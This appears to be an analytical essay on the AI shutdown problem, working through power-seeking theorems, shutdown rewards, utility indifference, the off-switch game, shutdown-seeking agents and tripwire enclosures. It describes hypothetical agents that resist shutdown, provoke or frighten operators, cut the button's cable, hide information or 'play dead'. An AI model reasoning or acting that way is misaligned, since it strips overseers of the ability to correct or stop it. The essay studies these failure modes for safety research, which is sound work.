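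These figures depend heavily on rewards never being negative. If rewards are uniform between −1 and 1, an agent with one live option shuts down half the time, whatever the value of γ. When every plan gives rewards forever, adding 1 to every reward doesn't change the agent's choice, because it raises all returns equally. But when shutdown gives a reward only once and γ is 0.9, adding 1 to every reward adds 10 to the return from the live option and 1 to the return from shutdown.

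Whether shutdown should give reward once or forever depends on the goal. If a robot's goal is to have furniture arranged a certain way, the arrangement may still count toward that goal long after the robot is switched off. A program that collects points in a game earns nothing more once it stops playing. For goals like the robot's, an argument can rely only on the number of options and how soon they start giving reward. For goals like the program's, it can also rely on how long the reward lasts, but that requires defending the assumption that running is usually worth something.

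### Randomness, cycles and reversible moves

The theorems also have limits that affect patient agents. One critic argued online that they generally fail in environments with randomness, may fail when the agent can go round in cycles, and don't apply in states where the agent can take a reversible action. The conditions in the paper support the point about randomness, but the other two claims are too broad.

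The critic's example was a version of Pac-Man in which at least one ghost always moves at random. Immediate death leads to one final screen with certainty, but no plan for staying alive does if the final screen shows where the ghosts are. Swapping states can't turn a certain outcome into an uncertain one, so the theorem about average reward doesn't apply. The paper's conclusion about Pac-Man therefore depends on the ghosts moving predictably.

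Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness can make the matching condition hard to meet, and they call for work on sets of outcomes that are "almost similar". In *Seeking Power is Convergently Instrumental in a Broad Class of Environments*, Turner extends the theorems beyond MDPs to agents that choose among finite sets of lotteries over outcomes. This allows for chance, but relabelling a lottery's outcomes doesn't change its probabilities.

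Turner replied to the critic that environments with almost the right symmetries should almost obey the theorems. He expected that, with uniform rewards, an action's probability of being optimal would change only gradually as the environment changed. Simple cases support him. In one, an average-optimal agent chooses between shutdown and two live options, each a gamble between two states of its own.

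| Chance that a live option leads to its main state | Shutdown is best |
|---|---|
| 100% | 33.3% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 50% | 38.3% |

Counts over orbits can change more abruptly. Suppose the only live option leads to state A 999 times in 1,000 and otherwise to state B, and that one of A, B and shutdown has a reward of 0 while the other two have 1. Shutdown is better in two of the three cases, when the 0 is on A or B, although when it is on B the difference is only a thousandth. If the live option always led to A, the orbit would split evenly. Turner's answer is therefore more convincing for probabilities under uniform rewards than for the claim about every orbit.

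A cycle in which the agent must keep moving works like a gamble, because the agent divides its time between several states. For example, a delivery robot might have a choice of two rounds, each alternating between two states. If it can't stop anywhere except by shutting down, shutdown is the only 1-cycle, so the corollary about avoiding 1-cycles doesn't apply, because it requires at least one other. With IID uniform rewards, the robot shuts down in 38.3 per cent of draws, the same as with the even gambles.

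But cycles don't rule out the theorems altogether. The theorem about average reward still applies to the eight-state environment, which has a cycle between L1 and L2.

The critic also described a one-way street of five states. A car can stay in any of them or drive on to the next, and the last state represents shutdown. With IID rewards, an average-optimal agent at the first state drives on four times out of five, because the best state is ahead that often, even though staying preserves more power. With uniform rewards and γ approaching 1, POWER is 5/6 at the first state and 4/5 at the second.

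Turner replied that most average-optimal agents still end up somewhere other than the last state. The theorem does not rank driving on against staying because their outcomes overlap. A car that stays for now can still reach every state it could reach by driving on. He agreed that the paper should have explained this condition better. The overlap disappears when an operator gives an agent one chance to accept shutdown, since an agent that is off can't reach any of the states open to one that stays on. The case of an agent that can shut itself down at any time is more like the car example.

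The same overlap explains Turner's example of choosing between college and trade school. College leads to two careers and trade school to a third, but a person can still attend college after trade school, so trade school gives more power. Going straight to college is still the better plan for most ways of rewarding the careers. In a similar small environment, Turner and colleagues calculate a POWER of 3/4 for one move and 2/3 for the other, but the move with more POWER is optimal in only a third of reward draws.

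Reversible moves are a problem when they create such overlaps. If an agent could return from R0 to Start, going right would no longer rule out the left side, and we could not use Proposition 6.9 to compare the two. But suppose an agent has only two moves, shutting down or entering a waiting room where it can stay or turn back. Swapping the waiting room with shutdown meets both conditions, so waiting does at least as well as shutdown in every orbit, at every discount rate. The average-reward result about shutdown needs no condition on reversible moves, because it concerns where agents end up, and an agent that has shut down stays shut down.

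## What happens when someone chooses the reward for shutdown

Every calculation so far has used a random reward for shutdown, as for every other state. In practice, an engineer can choose this reward, and reinforcement learning software usually sets it to zero already, because a finished episode earns nothing more. Once the shutdown reward is fixed, the proof that most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown no longer works, and how many do depends on the value chosen.

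### Why the swaps stop working

The proof takes a reward function that favours shutdown and swaps the shutdown reward with the reward for a live option. Turner and Tadepalli require the swapped function to belong to the set under consideration. If every function in that set gives shutdown a reward of 0.9, the swap produces a function outside the set unless the live option's reward is also 0.9.

The remaining permutations rearrange only the other states' rewards, which often doesn't affect whether survival is best. In the Pac-Man orbit, if death has utility 5, the cherry and the apple have utilities 10 and 0 in either order, and survival is best in both cases. If death has utility 10, death is best in both cases.

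In the environment with eight states, the cases can still be split between choosing shutdown and avoiding it, because some states are worth more to the agent than others. Suppose one of the seven other states has reward 1 and the rest have 0. If shutdown has reward 0.4, an average-optimal agent avoids it in four of the seven cases, when the 1 is on L1, L2, R1 or R2. If shutdown has reward 0.6, the average of one half from alternating between L1 and L2 is no longer enough, so the agent chooses shutdown in four cases and avoids it in three.

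This is consistent with the original theorem, which compares each reward function with the rest of its orbit. Turner and colleagues point out that if an agent is certain to be rewarded only for shutdown, shutdown has the most POWER of any state. A designer who chose that reward function deliberately has little reason to care about permutations that put the reward elsewhere.

The same problem arises in Krakovna and Kramar's theorem if the agent met the shutdown state in training. Suppose that rewards are IID, that every state pays for ever, and that in training an average-optimal agent chose shutdown over m familiar live options. Shutdown then has the highest of m + 1 rewards. The probability that it also beats k unfamiliar options is

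P(shutdown is still best) = (m + 1)/(m + 1 + k).

With no such training, m is 0 and the formula gives the usual 1/(k + 1). With nine familiar options and three new ones, the probability is 77 per cent instead of 25. With nine familiar options and a hundred new ones, it is 9 per cent instead of 1.

Training on shutdown therefore helps, but the benefit shrinks as new options are added if the agent values each of them independently of what it has learned. Thorstad finds that assumption implausible for current systems. He argues that an agent that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake, and that an agent might learn in the same way to honour requests to shut down. Such a general rule would not weaken as options are added.

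### How high the reward has to be

Suppose shutdown pays a fixed s at every step, and that k live options have independent rewards between 0 and 1. An average-optimal agent shuts down if all k rewards fall below s, so

P(shutdown is optimal) = sᵏ.

If s = 0.9, shutdown has a 73 per cent chance of winning with three live options and less than a 0.003 per cent chance with a hundred. For an even chance, its reward must be 0.79 with three options and 0.993 with a hundred. The counting argument therefore still disfavours shutdown for any s below the maximum of 1, but it now relies on the formula instead of permutations.

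Averaging sᵏ over all values of s between 0 and 1 gives 1/(k + 1) again. But fixing s at one half, the average reward, makes shutdown less likely than drawing s at random does. With three live options, the probability falls from 25 to 12.5 per cent, because fixing s at one half rules out the rewards close to 1 that a random draw sometimes gives.

If the reward for shutdown is at or above the ceiling on live rewards, shutdown wins however many options there are. If live rewards have no ceiling, no finite reward guarantees that shutdown wins, and the reward needed for an even chance may grow slowly or quickly as options are added. The table gives this reward. In the last row, a live reward exceeds any number x above 1 with probability 1/x, so very high rewards are fairly common.

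| Distribution of live rewards | 3 live options | 100 live options | 1,000,000 live options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.79 | 0.993 | 0.9999993 |
| Normal, mean 0 and variance 1 | 0.82 | 2.46 | 4.83 |
| Exceeds x with probability 1/x | 4.8 | 145 | 1.44 million |

With normally distributed rewards, doubling the shutdown reward from about 2.5 to about 5 makes up for a ten-thousandfold increase in the number of options. In the last row, the reward has to grow almost in proportion to the number of options. A designer usually knows the upper limit of the reward function used in training, but it is much harder to find out whether the goal an agent learns has the same limit, or any limit.

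### Zero reward after the end of an episode

Shutdown is usually given a reward of zero. If the k possible rewards for staying on are independent and symmetric about zero, shutdown is best only when all of them are negative, which happens in 2⁻ᵏ of draws.

An optimal agent chooses shutdown if staying on always brings negative reward and shutdown brings zero. *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) recounts an example that Martin and colleagues described in 2016. Their agent knows its environment, acts optimally, and receives only negative rewards except in an inescapable "death" state, where the reward is zero. It enters that state as soon as it can. The 2024 paper adds that such an agent is fairly safe but not very useful.

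A shutdown reward of zero therefore has no meaning until we know the live rewards. Adding a constant to the live rewards, but not to the shutdown reward, can reverse the agent's choice. Suppose the live rewards are uniform between −1 and 1 before we add the constant, and the shutdown reward stays at zero.

| Constant added to live rewards | Shuts down, 3 live options | Shuts down, 10 live options |
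|---|---|---|
| −1 | 100% | 100% |
| −0.5 | 42% | 5.6% |
| 0 | 12.5% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 1.6% | below 0.001% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |

Engineers add such constants for reasons unrelated to shutdown. To make an agent hurry through a maze, an engineer might give it a reward of -1 for each step and +10 for reaching the exit. If the exit is five steps away, the agent heads for it and gets a total reward of 5. If the exit is fifteen steps away, reaching it would give a total of -5, so if a pit one step away also ends the episode, the agent does better to jump in for a total of -1.

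Sometimes nobody chooses a value for dying, and the rest of the reward function determines it. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, cites experiments in which agents rewarded for curiosity avoided dying in games. Death only sent them back to the beginning, which they had seen so often that it offered nothing new.

### Why no constant makes an agent wait

If a designer sets the shutdown reward high enough that shutting down beats every alternative, the agent will shut down without anyone asking. People want an agent that works until they ask it to stop. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, sets out three requirements for such an agent. The agent should shut down when someone presses a button, try neither to prevent nor to cause the press, and otherwise pursue its goals competently.

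A fixed reward can meet the second demand only by coincidence. Suppose an agent's best option while it stays on gives a reward of 0.8 per step, and there is a 50 per cent chance that someone will press the shutdown button if the agent does not interfere. The agent can lower that chance to 10 per cent or raise it to 90 per cent. Its expected reward per step is as follows.

| Reward for shutdown | Prevent the press (10%) | Leave the button (50%) | Cause the press (90%) |
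|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

Leaving the button alone is never strictly best. It ties for best only when the shutdown reward exactly equals that of the best live option, which has probability zero if the live rewards come from a continuous distribution. With k live options and a shutdown reward of s, the agent tries to cause the press in a fraction sᵏ of draws and tries to prevent it in the rest.

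Thornley proves a more general version that does not need rewards or random draws. It covers an agent whose choices affect only the probability that someone presses the button. If the agent prefers what it expects to happen without a press, it reliably tries to prevent one, and if it prefers what it expects after a press, it tries to cause one. Most of the conditions are ordinary requirements that the agent be consistent and think one step ahead. The exception is that the agent must not care whether it has interfered with the button, apart from the effects of interfering.

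A second theorem shows why making the agent indifferent between short and long runs doesn't solve the problem. Suppose an agent looks for facts and can find from zero to five in either a short run or a long one. That gives 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. If the agent can compare any two runs, and always prefers more facts when the runs are equally long, it can be indifferent in at most six of these pairs, so it has a reason to interfere in at least 30.

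A patient agent will interfere even if it has to give up some reward now. In the first row of the table, preventing the press is worth 0.08 per step. If the benefit starts at the next step, an agent with γ at 0.9 would give up as much as 0.72 now to get it, and one with γ at 0.99 would give up as much as 7.92. Thornley proves in a third theorem that agents patient enough to be useful will often accept such losses, and that more patient agents will accept larger ones.

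Researchers have tried several ways to avoid this problem, and each gives shutdown a different value. The table shows these values when the best option that keeps the agent on is worth 0.8 per step.

| Proposal | Off after a request | Off without a request |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus for obeying | 0.9 | 0 |
| Utility indifference | 0.8, and always equal to the best live option | 0 |
| Off-switch game | 0, but the request makes carrying on look worse than 0 | 0 |
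| Shutdown as the main goal | more than any live option | more than any live option |
| Preferences only between runs of equal length | no comparison | no comparison |

### Rewards that depend on a request

One fix is to split shutdown into two states, one for an agent that has received a request and one for an agent that hasn't. With the values in the first row of the table, the agent stays on until someone asks it to shut down, then complies. But it gets 0.9 if asked and 0.8 if not, so it will frighten its operators into asking if it can.

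Lowering the bonus to 0.7 removes that incentive, but then the agent prefers to ignore the request. The designer can penalise running after a request so that it is worth less than 0.7, and the agent then complies. But the agent still prefers the 0.8 it gets if no request comes, so it has a reason to hide from its operators anything that might prompt one.

Utility indifference removes both incentives by adjusting the bonus as the agent's prospects change. Stuart Armstrong proposed it, and Soares and colleagues analysed it in 2015. After someone presses the button, the agent's rewards favour shutting down, and it also receives a bonus equal to the value it expected from carrying on minus the value it expects after the press. If carrying on is worth 0.8 and being off is worth 0, the bonus is 0.8. If the agent finds a better way to carry on, worth 0.95, the bonus rises to 0.95. The tie in the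 middle row of the button table therefore holds for every draw of rewards.

Thornley's theorems don't apply here because they assume that the value of shutdown doesn't depend on the agent's other options, and now it does. But the agent is indifferent to whether the button works. Suppose the button's cable uses a little power, and cutting it would raise the agent's reward from 0.8 to 0.801. The agent plans as though nobody will ever press the button, so it cuts the cable. Soares and colleagues wanted more from a corrigible agent, meaning one that cooperates with correction. Thorstad reports that their definition includes a tendency to repair its safety measures when they break.

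The correction is also hard to calculate in practice, because it requires knowing the agent's utility function precisely, and nobody knows how to write one down for a system that acquired its goals in training.

### Requests as information

In the off-switch game, published in 2017, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues set the reward for shutdown at zero. The agent has a plan but does not know what the plan is worth to the person who holds the switch. It can carry out the plan, switch itself off, or let the person decide.

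Suppose the plan is worth 10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and the person knows which. Going ahead is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Letting the person decide is worth 6 on average, because the person stops the plan whenever it is bad. The agent therefore does better on average when the switch works, and the person's use of it shows the agent that the plan was bad.

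This depends on the agent staying less reliable than the person. Let p be the agent's probability that the plan is good, and let e be the probability that the person makes the wrong decision. Going ahead is worth 20p − 10 and deferring is worth 10p − 10e, so deferring is better only when e is below 1 − p. An agent that is 95 per cent sure of its plan stops deferring to anyone who is wrong more than one time in twenty. Conitzer raises a related worry about leaving the decision to people, who may be unable to judge whether a system is dangerous and, even if they can, may be unwilling to give up its benefits.

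Thorstad thinks this line of work weakens Thornley's first theorem as an argument for catastrophe. The theorem describes what an agent prefers when nobody has asked it for anything, but a request would change its beliefs. Suppose carrying on is worth 1 if all goes well and −100 if it causes a catastrophe, while being off is worth 0. If the agent puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a thousand, carrying on is worth about 0.9. If an urgent request raises its estimate to one in ten, carrying on is worth −9.1 and the agent wants to shut down.

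An agent may also care about the request itself. Thorstad's dog would rather eat what it has found on its walk than leave it, but when told to drop it, the dog would rather obey. An agent that respects people's wishes in this way cares whether it has interfered with the button after a request, so it doesn't meet one of the theorem's conditions.

The reply that the agent treats requests as information is the stronger of the two, because it gives the agent a reason to want to hear them. An agent that merely dislikes disobeying may prefer that nobody gets the chance to ask. Thornley also doubts that training could produce an aversion to tampering that was strong and general enough to rely on, because we can predict so little about the systems that training produces. Thorstad answers that we would need to train this aversion only if the agent were otherwise disposed to cause a catastrophe and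 ignore requests to stop, which is what the argument was supposed to show.

### Agents that want to shut down

Developers can also try to make use of the fact that a high constant reward for shutdown makes an agent seek shutdown. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose agents whose only final goal is to be shut down. They argue that developers might be able to train this goal with reinforcement learning, and that it avoids some of the dangerous tendencies of other goals. They also argue that it works as a tripwire, because an agent that gains a dangerous ability will use it to shut itself down.

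Conitzer adds a secondary goal, so that the agent first tries to shut down and, if it fails, does useful work in the meantime. (Alternatively, the developers can promise to shut it down in return for good work.) He describes two enclosures, one inside the other, with the off switch between them. The outer one is as strong as the developers can make it, while the inner one is deliberately weak, so that any ability worth worrying about is enough to get through it. If the developers worry that the agent might gain free access to the internet, they can set up a public web page and shut the agent down the first time it visits. If they worry about manipulation, they can offer puzzles about what other people are thinking, which should be easier than actually manipulating someone.

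Shutdown is worth more than every live option, but the agent cannot reach it, so the argument about power still partly applies. Until the agent can reach the switch, anything that would help it get there is useful, and Conitzer accepts that it might gather power to do so. The scheme works only if the agent can use every dangerous ability to open the inner enclosure before it can use that ability for anything else.

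The agent might also shut down in a way nobody wants. It could blow up the world, or first build other systems to make sure it stays off. If the goal is instead to press the button, the agent might find a way to press it without shutting down, and then gather resources to press it again and again. Conitzer suggests making the goal to press the button and thereby shut down.

Soares and colleagues had objected that such an agent would manipulate people into switching it off. The arithmetic of the bonus for obeying supports this objection, since an agent that values being off above everything has the strongest possible reason to provoke its operators. Goldstein and Robinson argue that their proposal can overcome the problem.

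Imperfect learning can also keep an agent from shutting down. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers an agent that confuses the reward for reaching a goal with the value of getting closer to it. If the goal is shutdown, the agent may get a small reward for each step towards the switch and so have a reason never to reach it. Suppose shutdown gives a reward of 1 once and each step towards it gives 0.2. With γ at 0.9, an agent that can keep approaching forever gets a discounted total of 2, so it stays on.

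Conitzer is at least as worried about the developers. If the agent keeps switching itself off, they may strengthen the inner enclosure until it does its work, which would remove the safeguard. Or the agent might work well for years and find the way out only after people had come to depend on it.

### Refusing to compare long runs with short ones

Thornley's own proposal drops the assumption that an agent can compare any two outcomes. The agent has preferences only between runs of the same length. It prefers four facts to three when both runs are short or both are long, but it has no preference between a short run with three facts and a long run with four.

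An agent that cannot compare two runs differs from one that is indifferent between them. If someone slightly improves the longer run by adding a fact to it, the indifferent agent now prefers that run and has a reason to protect itself. The agent that cannot compare them still has no preference. The second theorem, with its limit of six ties in 36, does not apply to this agent.

Thorstad describes how Cullen and colleagues trained agents in this way in 2026. The agents moved about on small grids, collecting coins, and could press a button that made the game last longer. The training reward favoured agents that varied the length of their games. The researchers then scored each agent on two measures. Neutrality is the entropy of the lengths it chose,

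−Σ P(l) log₂ P(l),

where P(l) is the probability that the game lasts l steps. With two possible lengths it is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time and 0 if it always chooses the same one. Usefulness compares the coins the agent collected with the most it could have collected in a game of that length. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both.

Thorstad objects that an agent can get the maximum score on Cullen and colleagues' measure of usefulness and still do badly. In his example, the game lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses the button. An ordinary agent presses it and collects more coins, while a neutral agent presses it only half the time. Thorstad compares the neutral agent to a man who reasons that he will be better off not paying his taxes whether or not he goes to prison, and forgets that not paying makes prison more likely. The loss has no upper limit, since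 the longer game may contain any number of coins. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

A neutral agent can lose any number of coins compared with the best agent, but the share it loses is limited. With two possible lengths, it plays the better game half the time, so it collects at least half of what the best agent would. With ten possible lengths, it might collect only a tenth. It loses nothing where the operators decide how long it runs, because it does its best whatever the length.

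Thorstad calls this loss a safety tax and doubts that it is worth accepting, because he thinks the case for widespread resistance to shutdown is weak. But the ability being lost is the one that worries Thornley. An agent that will extend its run to collect more coins will also resist shutdown for the same reason, unless it can tell which extensions its operators would welcome. Thorstad's alternative depends on agents being able to do that.

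### Small changes to the environment

If one of these methods works and an agent shuts down in testing, its operators will then use it in a slightly different setting. Gunter and colleagues ask when the agent will still shut down there. They model shutdown as a set of safe states that the agent can't leave, and they find two cases in which the behaviour is stable and one in which it isn't.

The first stable case concerns agents that act nearly optimally for a known reward function. Suppose every policy within ε of the best return reaches a safe state in fewer than N steps on average. Gunter and colleagues prove that in any sufficiently similar environment, every policy within ε/2 of the best return reaches a safe state in fewer than N + 1 steps on average, provided it does not "play dead". They measure similarity with a bisimulation metric, which treats two environments as close if their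 states offer nearly the same rewards and lead to nearly the same places. Splitting one state into two keeps the environments close, as long as the pair behaves much like the original.

If shutdown has a fixed reward of 0.9 and the best live option has a reward of 0.8, changing each reward by less than 0.05 cannot reverse their order. The counting argument instead concerns adding options. A new live option with a reward of 0.95 makes the agent stay on, but it is unlike any option that was there before, so the new environment is not close to the old one.

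The unstable case is playing dead, where the agent enters a state that is nearly identical to shutdown but that it can leave. Suppose a standby state gives a reward of 0.9, as shutdown does, but has a one-in-a-million chance at each step of returning the agent to the start. Standby is almost as good as shutdown, so a nearly optimal agent may choose it every time and never shut down. Reducing the chance of return makes the two states more similar but doesn't solve the problem.

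The other stable case covers systems such as language models, whose behaviour researchers can study without knowing any reward function. The states are numerical representations of the text the model receives, and the actions are the pieces of text it produces. A slight change in the wording of a user's request slightly changes the representation and the probabilities of the model's responses. Gunter and colleagues prove a limit on how quickly the probability of shutting down can fall as inputs become less similar to those used in testing.

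Their definition of safety is weaker than what Thornley asks for. An agent counts as safe if it shuts down eventually, even if it first ignores a request or talks its operators out of making one. Developers can tighten the definition by counting only states in which the agent shut down within, say, five minutes. The results also assume the agent behaves well in the first environment, so they can only extend an existing solution to the shutdown problem.
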